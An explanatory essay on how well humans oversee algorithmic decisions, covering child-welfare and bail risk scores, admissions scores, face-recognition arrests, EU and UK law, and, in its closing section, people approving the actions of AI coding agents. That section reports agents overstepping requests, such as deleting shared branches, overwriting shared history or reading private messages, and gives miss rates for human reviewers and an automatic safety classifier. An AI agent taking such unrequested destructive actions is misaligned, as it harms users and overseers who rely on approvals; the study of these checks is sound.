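A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool made it possible to see how staff responded to wrong scores. For a time, some of the tool's database queries returned zeros for families that did have records, so it calculated some scores from false information. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct, but a few were far off. The county later discovered the fault and made it public.

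De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared both versions with the staff's decisions. They excluded cases where staff had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law required staff to investigate. This left 11,802 reports about 27,575 children, counting a child once per report.

They first checked that staff were using the tool. A score of 18 or more for a child's risk of removal from home triggered a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which families staff investigated but not how many.

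Staff investigated 66% of the cases in which the flag appeared on the screen, but only 57% of those in which it appeared by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. The two rates would have been equal if staff had overridden flags at random, so they were modestly better than chance at picking out the mistaken flags.

Staff did much better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the flag whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

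This is strong evidence that staff did not simply defer to the score. If they had, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct scores were. The decisions also concerned real children, and the fault was an accident, so staff were not changing their behavior for an experimenter.

The screeners had information that the faulty calculation lacked. They heard the phone call, which the model never used, and in which a teacher or neighbour might describe an injury or a child left alone. They could also check the county's records for the family history that the software had misread as zero. They had practice in doing so, because they had screened calls for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

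The tool did not explain its scores. The researchers suggest that an explanation could have exposed the fault, since staff might have noticed an incorrect zero. But an explanation might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

The study doesn't show that people can spot a bad score by looking at it, because the fault did not affect families at random. The software had little data to lose on a family with no record, so the families whose scores were much too low would mostly have had long histories. Staff who read those histories would have been concerned whatever the score was, which improves the decision whether or not they realised that the software had made a mistake.

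The "correct" score is also only what the model would have calculated from the right data, which may differ from the true risk. Later decisions give the "correct" score some support. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

When the displayed score was too high, staff clearly corrected it only at the top of the scale. In most of these cases they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the score, so that requirement did not stop them from doing so. It may even have helped by bringing in a second person, but nobody tested this.

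### Judges with risk scores

US judges often see a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. A Kentucky reform tied the recommended bail decision to such a score. Lee and colleagues report that Alex Albright found judges set harsher terms than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The judges were certainly using their own judgment, but calling their overrides corrections would be a mistake. By contrast, another study they describe found that staff in Allegheny County narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

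Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in sentencing. They found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Over time, judges used the scores less. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth calls for a lighter sentence. Data on who reoffended would not settle that disagreement, because it is about the purpose of a sentence.

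People in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount these errors when the recommendation was too high, but were more likely to follow recommendations that were too low for violent offences, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Allegheny's staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Reviewers can evidently be much better at catching errors in one direction than in the other, and a single override rate may not show this difference.

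None of this shows what the same judge would have done without a score. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed that question. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores and local policy into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that the judge's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money.

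*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a 30-month trial, run between 2017 and 2019, in which a single judge decided all the cases. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Case numbers were assigned in order of arrival, so the choice of which cases got a printout was effectively random.

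According to Lee and colleagues' summary, providing the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. The printout could still have changed individual decisions in ways that cancelled out, such as more bail for some defendants and less for others. Results from one judge also may not apply to others. But the result shows why researchers need a comparison group before they treat agreement as deference. If a judge agrees with 85% of the recommendations, but the judge's decisions would have matched 85% of them without the printout too, the agreement isn't evidence that the software influenced the judge.

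The Dane County judge also had information beyond the scores and the data behind them, and the law required the judge to consider matters such as the defendant's ties to the community. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later experiment with the same assessment in four Utah counties, where judges had less information. They made the first decision about release from paper files, without a hearing, and saw the charges, the police officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they chose to look up. If outside information makes judges rely less on a score, the score should have more influence in Utah than in Dane County.

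### Two scores for the same applicant

In a laboratory, researchers can show people invented scores at random, but assigning such scores to real college applicants would be unfair to them. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem at a selective US university where admissions officers already used software to help decide which applications to look at first.

The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission, using the same method but training one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%) in different bands on a scale of 1 to 10. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half bands. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from.

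For applicants on whom the models disagreed, the effect of the score is

effect = share admitted when officers saw the higher score − share admitted when they saw the lower one.

The effect was 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If officers were following the score, the effect should have grown as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not do so consistently.

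Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to get in. The random assignment suggests that this was mostly because officers and software were responding to the same strengths in the applications. Without random assignment, the pattern could have been read as evidence that the scores were driving admissions.

The study rules out officers admitting whomever the software favours, but not a moderate influence that some applicants would care about. The margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

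The study also couldn't establish whether officers paid little attention to the score or used it sensibly and disregarded small differences. Either explanation would ease concern about arbitrary scores, but neither shows that officers would catch a bad score, because both models were reasonable and admissions have no single right answer. The software also had a modest role, since no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically and officers had recommendation letters that weren't among the models' inputs.

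### When reviewers correct the machine

Volunteers in the laboratory experiments deferred to the software more than officials did in most of these field studies. The volunteers usually had only the material the software had already processed, while the Allegheny staff and the admissions officers had more. That is probably the most important difference, but the field studies did not vary working conditions one at a time, so any list of what makes human review effective is partly inference.

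The best-supported explanation is that officials have information the software lacks. Allegheny's staff had the call and the original records. In a trial of student advising at Georgia State University, advisers plausibly relied on context the algorithm lacked for about two-thirds of their interventions. To help, this information has to be independent of the software's errors.

Officials need time to catch errors because someone has to open the file. The Spanish finding about workload and the complaints about Polish job offices both suggest this. The researchers say Allegheny's staff had time to consult the records, but nobody measured how many extra minutes it takes to catch one more error.

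Reviewers also need the authority to raise or lower the assessed risk. VioGén lets them only raise it. That rule is defensible because a missed danger can be fatal, but it prevents reviewers from correcting false alarms, which use up protection that other women may need. Allegheny allowed staff to depart from the score in either direction, though some departures needed a supervisor's approval. Authority alone is not enough, as Kentucky's judges had plenty of it. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

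The last condition, equal blame, has the least direct evidence, but a calculation like the one for arrests shows why it should matter. Let *q* be the reviewer's probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let B_override be the blame for overriding a correct recommendation, and B_follow the blame for following a wrong one. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will override only when

*q* > B_override / (B_override + B_follow).

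If reviewers are blamed equally for wrongly overriding a recommendation and for wrongly following one, they override whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override carries nine times as much blame, they override only when they are more than 90% sure that the machine is wrong, so a reviewer who is 80% sure will still follow it. To an observer, this looks like automation bias, but the reviewer already thinks the machine is probably wrong, so training in how to spot mistakes would not help.

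Equal blame here means that a reviewer who causes harm by agreeing with the software should answer for it as much as one who causes the same harm by disagreeing. It doesn't require treating a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad. An agency that asks for written reasons only when staff override the software, or investigates only the overrides that go wrong, makes agreement the safer choice for staff. It could reduce this pressure by also checking a random sample of the recommendations that staff followed.

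## What laws and courts accept as a human decision

The law partly determines how much blame a reviewer risks by agreeing with a machine. The reviewer may have to defend the decision in court if it counts as their own, but the institution may have had no right to act on it if it counts as the machine's. The test in some laws is whether a person took part, and in others it is how much the machine's output influenced the result. A few laws require a particular step, such as finding evidence that did not come from the software.

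### An uncorroborated match in Kentucky

Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied solely on face recognition to identify him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Kilmer obtained a warrant, police jailed Osorio, and a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank during the attempt. ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, though published accounts disagree about the date.

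Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and invoked qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that was already clear. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, *Osorio v. Kilmer*. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio.

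The ruling came before any trial, so the judge had to assume that the facts in Osorio's complaint were true. Kilmer may still show that he had other evidence. A federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in Kentucky. If Kilmer appeals, the appeals court's decision could matter much more, because its rulings bind federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

Read literally, the judge's rule covers strong matches as well as weak ones. In the earlier calculation, a sharp photo, a leading algorithm and a very strict threshold gave a candidate a 99% chance of being the culprit. An arrest on that match alone would still rest on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. Applying the rule even here makes some sense, because a detective seldom knows the false-match rate for the photo in hand, and even a correct match shows only who is in the picture.

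It is harder to decide what corroborates a match. Police investigating the murder of Blake Story searched for a face with Clearview AI's software, and the result led them to Qeyeon Tolbert. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that in January 2025 Richard McMonagle, a state judge in Cleveland, Ohio, likened the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself.

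US courts have long experience with anonymous tips. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter accused a couple of selling drugs and predicted how they would travel to Florida and back. Police watched them make much of the predicted trip, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough for a search warrant. Confirming the couple's address would have shown much less, since any neighbour could have known it. By the same reasoning, a phone record that puts the suspect at the scene adds a lot to a face match, while a line-up pick adds little because a witness would tend to pick an innocent lookalike too.

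Unlike in the wrongful arrests, the software may have been right in Tolbert's case. Police used the match to get a warrant for his home and charged him with murder after finding evidence there. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police hid their reliance on face recognition from the judge who signed the warrant. McMonagle excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief in April that cites Bhatta and Pangelinan's study of blurred photos. A search can therefore be unlawful even if it finds the right man, because a warrant must be justified by what police knew when they requested it.

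A judge who knows that software was involved can at least ask about it. In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man suspected of drunk driving because an AI-generated police report made it impossible to determine probable cause, according to Hatchett (2026), in *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, adds that the arresting officer had used AI to write the report. The problem was in how the report relayed what the officer saw, which a judge needs to know. Software had played no part in picking the suspect.

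Lawsuits like Osorio's could make detectives more careful by increasing the blame they face for following a wrong match. But in *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers personally paid only about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police. The lawsuits may put more pressure on the officers' employers, who can change the rules and training.

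### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

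Because of the word "solely", a bank could avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal and saying that a human had decided. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warned that people may follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility, and that many risks of discrimination are therefore similar whether or not a person takes part.

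European regulators had tried to close the gap in guidelines adopted the same year. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. This put the burden of proof on Uber, which had the records, rather than on the drivers.

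The European Court of Justice went further in December 2023 with its ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

The court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the bank would be responsible for the refusal but unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not be responsible for anything. Under the ruling, SCHUFA may produce such scores only if one of the exceptions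 in Article 22 applies.

Involving a bank employee therefore no longer guarantees that a decision counts as human. The test is how much the score influences the decision, which is difficult to measure. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. But people can agree with a score most of the time without being much influenced by it, as the study of college admissions officers showed. A bank could measure the influence by hiding the score from staff in a random sample of cases, but the ruling does not require this.

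It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. The Dutch childcare model selected applications, and an official then checked the paperwork. A lawyer for the parents could argue that the official drew strongly on the score in choosing whom to investigate. The tax office could reasonably reply that the debt resulted from the missing receipts and the all-or-nothing rule.

A 2016 EU directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police investigations. It forbids solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person's interests, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. An arrest after a face search would seldom break this rule, because an officer almost always makes the arrest.

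Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also specify by regulation whether certain kinds of involvement are meaningful.

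The new wording puts into law what European regulators had only recommended, so having a clerk click through a queue of cases clearly isn't enough. But the same act made automated decisions easier to use. Organisations may generally make them if they tell the people affected and let them object, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. A company that used to pay for token reviews may now drop them and admit that the software decides. That could be better for the people affected, who would at least know they were appealing against a decision made by software.

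Regulators and judges have a lot of room to decide what counts as "meaningful." The police reviewer in the earlier example would probably pass, since he had authority and all the available images and spent an hour on two photos. He still explained away a scar and confirmed the wrong man. The claims reviewer, with a minute per file and no medical records, would probably fail. A test of this kind is therefore much better at detecting rubber-stamping than automation bias.

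### Two people for one face

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, public benefits and police work. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

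Article 14 of the EU AI Act also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from surveillance footage, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where legislators consider it disproportionate, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

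Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to take effect for them on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence of how it works in practice.

Earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of how often the two-person check would miss a false match. Howard and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photos labeled as the same person, and the volunteers wrongly agreed for 25% of the pairs that showed different people. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would confirm a false match about 6% of the time. But some pairs are hard for everyone. If reviewers rejected all of the easier half of the false matches and each independently accepted 50% of the harder half, each would still accept 25% overall, but both would accept 12.5%, twice the rate if all their errors were independent.

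The check would also reject many correct matches. The volunteers confirmed 72% of true matches with the label "same", so two independent reviewers would both confirm only 52%. Trained specialists should confirm more true matches and fewer false ones. The law requires competence, but the passport officers' scores varied so widely that a training certificate may not show it.

"Separately" is the most valuable word in Article 14's verification rule because it should prevent a second reviewer from signing just because the first one did. Both reviewers can still look at the same blurred photo, though. A police force would learn more if one person compared the faces and another found out where the suspect had been. Article 14 requires only that the identification be verified, and even a perfectly verified identification can be of a regular customer who was somewhere else on the night of the crime.

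The AI Act excludes military uses. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it is about how weapon systems work. An analyst would find no guidance in it on how to check an old database entry like the one for the school in Minab.

### Rules that name a step

Robert Williams's *First Amended Complaint* named the City of Detroit and its police chief as well as a detective, so a settlement could change the whole department's rules. Under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. After a face search, they may hold a line-up only if they already have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit its cases since 2017 in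 which face recognition had helped police get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

A supervisor can check whether an officer followed this rule by looking in the file for the other evidence and whether it came before the line-up, regardless of how hard the officer thought about the match. Florida had no such rule when a judge signed the warrant for Robert Dillon, five weeks after the Detroit settlement. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, police got that warrant with the same sequence of search and line-up.

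Even under this rule, an officer might count a similar build or a matching jacket as independent evidence, although both could come from the same video as the search photo. The rule would be stricter if it defined independent evidence as evidence unlikely to point to an innocent lookalike.

Under the police policy templates in Kentucky League of Cities (2023) and Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Judge Meredith later wrote something close to this. Osorio's complaint describes a similar policy in Florence, but it evidently did not prevent his arrest. AI Incident Database's *Florence Kentucky Police Department* also links the department to a January 2025 entry about agencies that allegedly bypassed investigative standards.

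The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. An evaluated algorithm can still perform badly, so the policy also calls for a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups, but it leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in. A more useful part of the policy requires agencies to keep up-to-date records of every face examination. These records are subject to the rules on evidence that could help the defence, so a defendant like Willie Allen Lynch, who never got the other candidates' photos, could ask for them.

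Officers can also break a corroboration rule they know. Jason Killinger's amended complaint says that the Reno officer who arrested him testified in January 2026 that the arrest required corroboration "and there was none", according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The best time to enforce a corroboration rule is before the arrest, when a prosecutor or judge can refuse a warrant application that lists no evidence besides the face match. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

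Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, favours requiring a separate warrant for face recognition searches. This would bring in a judge earlier and could prevent searches for trivial reasons. But the judge would decide before the software returned a match, so someone would still have to check whether the match was correct.

A California law in force since January 2025 prohibits health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also bars insurers from using tools that base their output solely on data about groups.

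The list of things to consider is the strongest part, because a signature alone can mean very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was a simple way to speed up payments for routine procedures. If the figures are right, doctors formally made every decision but didn't have time to read the patients' medical histories.

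California's law sets no minimum time for a doctor's review. But state regulators can inspect how insurers use these tools, so they could compare the number of refusals with the hours that doctors worked. The law might not have changed much at UnitedHealth, which says that only doctors refuse care and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. Federal law also largely governs the Medicare Advantage plans in that dispute.

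No one seems to have published a comparison of arrests in Detroit, or of insurance refusals in California, before and after the new rules. Comparing totals would not be enough. Detroit police could make fewer arrests after face searches because they had dropped weak cases, or because they had stopped recording the searches. In California, refusals could fall because reviews had improved or because doctors had changed what they ask for. An auditor would need to take a random sample of files from both periods and check whether they contained the required evidence.

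Most of the 15 police departments that the *Washington Post* found making uncorroborated arrests had policies against them, which suggests that general warnings are a weak safeguard. Only doctors could issue naviHealth's refusals, yet patients won 97% of their appeals against them. Detroit's rule is more specific than those police policies and is backed by a court, so it probably has a better chance of working.

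### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that research mostly shows people can't do this reliably, and that explanations and training have not fixed the problem.

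He also argues that such rules can do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, and the promise of oversight makes the system look safe enough to adopt. When the system goes wrong, the blame shifts from the people who bought and designed it to that official. The Pinellas sheriff's office came close to this when it called Dillon's arrest "a people problem".

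Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it planned to rely on human review, it would need evidence that the review works. The public or its representatives could then examine the agency's case and reject the algorithm. This moves the main check from the reviewer to whoever sets up the system, and the mistake in Robodebt was in the setup.

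The field evidence is the best reason to think Green is too pessimistic. Allegheny County's staff caught many badly wrong scores because they had the phone call and the original records. A policy that removed the staff, or told them to follow the score, would have made those decisions worse. But Green also wants evidence that review works before a system goes into use, and most agencies have none. Allegheny's researchers could show that it worked there because a software fault happened to give them a test.

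In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people are involved in decisions for reasons besides correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons, treating people with dignity and having someone to hold responsible. They want lawmakers to specify the human's role and then provide for it. A patient who has lost insurance cover may reasonably want to speak to someone who can listen, even if that person rarely changes the result. The danger is that an agency will offer the conversation as proof that its decisions are accurate.

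Johann Laux takes seriously Green's evidence that human overseers can be unreliable, but thinks institutions can keep them and plan for this. His *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes treating overseers with the same suspicion that democracies apply to other people in power, for example by making them justify their decisions and limiting how long they serve. This would add cost and require someone to supervise the overseers.

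Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that require only meaningful review. It applies less to Detroit's rule, because requiring independent evidence would help even if officers were no better at comparing faces than anyone else. Still, the Detroit rule could make face recognition more acceptable to the public and so increase its use. If a rule halved the share of searches that led to a wrongful arrest but police ran three times as many searches, wrongful arrests would rise by half. Whether that would be worth it depends on how many more culprits the police caught, which nobody has measured.

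Legislators could use planted test cases, like those White and colleagues suggested for passport officers, to act on Green's proposal. Before getting permission to use a system, and every year afterward, an agency could report what share of known errors its reviewers catch. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the output, but it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch.

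## Evidence on people who approve the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Face-recognition software only returns a list of candidates, but an agent takes one action after another, so its user may have to approve dozens of small actions in an afternoon. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, where agents spread first. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, planted dangerous commands among the agent requests that 1,053 reviewers had to approve, and published the share the reviewers caught.

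### What the user sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works on a developer's own files. To fix a bug, it can read and edit the code, run tests and install missing components. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could read files freely but by default needed approval to change a file or run a command. It asked for approval with a permission prompt, a short message that showed the proposed action and let the user allow or refuse it. Users could turn off the prompts for a whole type of command.

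A command can look correct and still go beyond the request. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent searched for branches with matching names and issued a command to delete them from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Because the user had asked for branches to be deleted, a reviewer reading the approval prompt would have to notice where the branches were to catch the problem.

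How much a missed error matters depends on whether someone can undo it. Programmers usually keep code under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can reverse a bad edit in seconds. They can't take back a password that an agent has posted on a public website, and they can restore a deleted database only if a backup survives. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions one at a time, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, a user who had to approve only the irreversible actions would see about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions.

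Prompts don't always make clear which actions people can reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools show this more clearly, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. They were still warier of some requests than others, and 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the entire C drive.

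### How often people refuse

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so that rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a task. They may find it easier to disagree with a plan than with one line of code, because a plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language and they know what they wanted. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste.

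The experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The testers worked on a coding task in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

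Anthropic then ran its automatic reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so a rule requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the automatic reviewer stopped alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have refused about 16 of those 116. The testers were therefore less likely to catch a command that the automatic reviewer missed than one that it blocked.

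The testers had no real files to lose, so a developer with a live customer database might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than the over-broad branch deletion. Earlier research on repeated warnings would also predict the drop from 17% to 5%.

Anthropic found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. It argues that a law requiring approval of each action would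 add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The two trends fit that interpretation, but they don't show that experienced users stop the right actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can also struggle to keep up with the agent they are watching. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operated websites, with the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

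### Why Anthropic moved approvals to software

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Reading files and editing code within the project need no review, because reading changes nothing and edits can be undone. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions. It first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders anything flagged. If an action is blocked, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

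When Anthropic introduced the system in March, it reported that the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by its staff. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic tested only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate with both checks could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

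In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Users who review the agent's actions themselves have an advantage here, because they know what they meant.

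Anthropic acknowledged in March that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it argued that the typical user does not review that carefully, though it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to favor automatic review. It says business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes.

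The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises keeping manual approval for the riskiest work, so manually approved sessions could contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

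Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and independent commentator on AI tools, agreed with the main argument that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Studies by outside researchers

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond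 the tasks.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, only one of which was dangerous. Yan's sessions were also too short to cause much fatigue. Even so, people allowed 40% of the unrequested actions. Not all of these were mistakes, since 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport about a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

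Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. When prompted about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action individually. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but the study can't establish that, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment.

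Reviewers also have to check the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions, but the programmers fixed 28 of these 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager could not have relied on their confidence to judge whether the code worked.

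The time programmers spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they fixed the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed more of the faults (57%) than beginners did (17%). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

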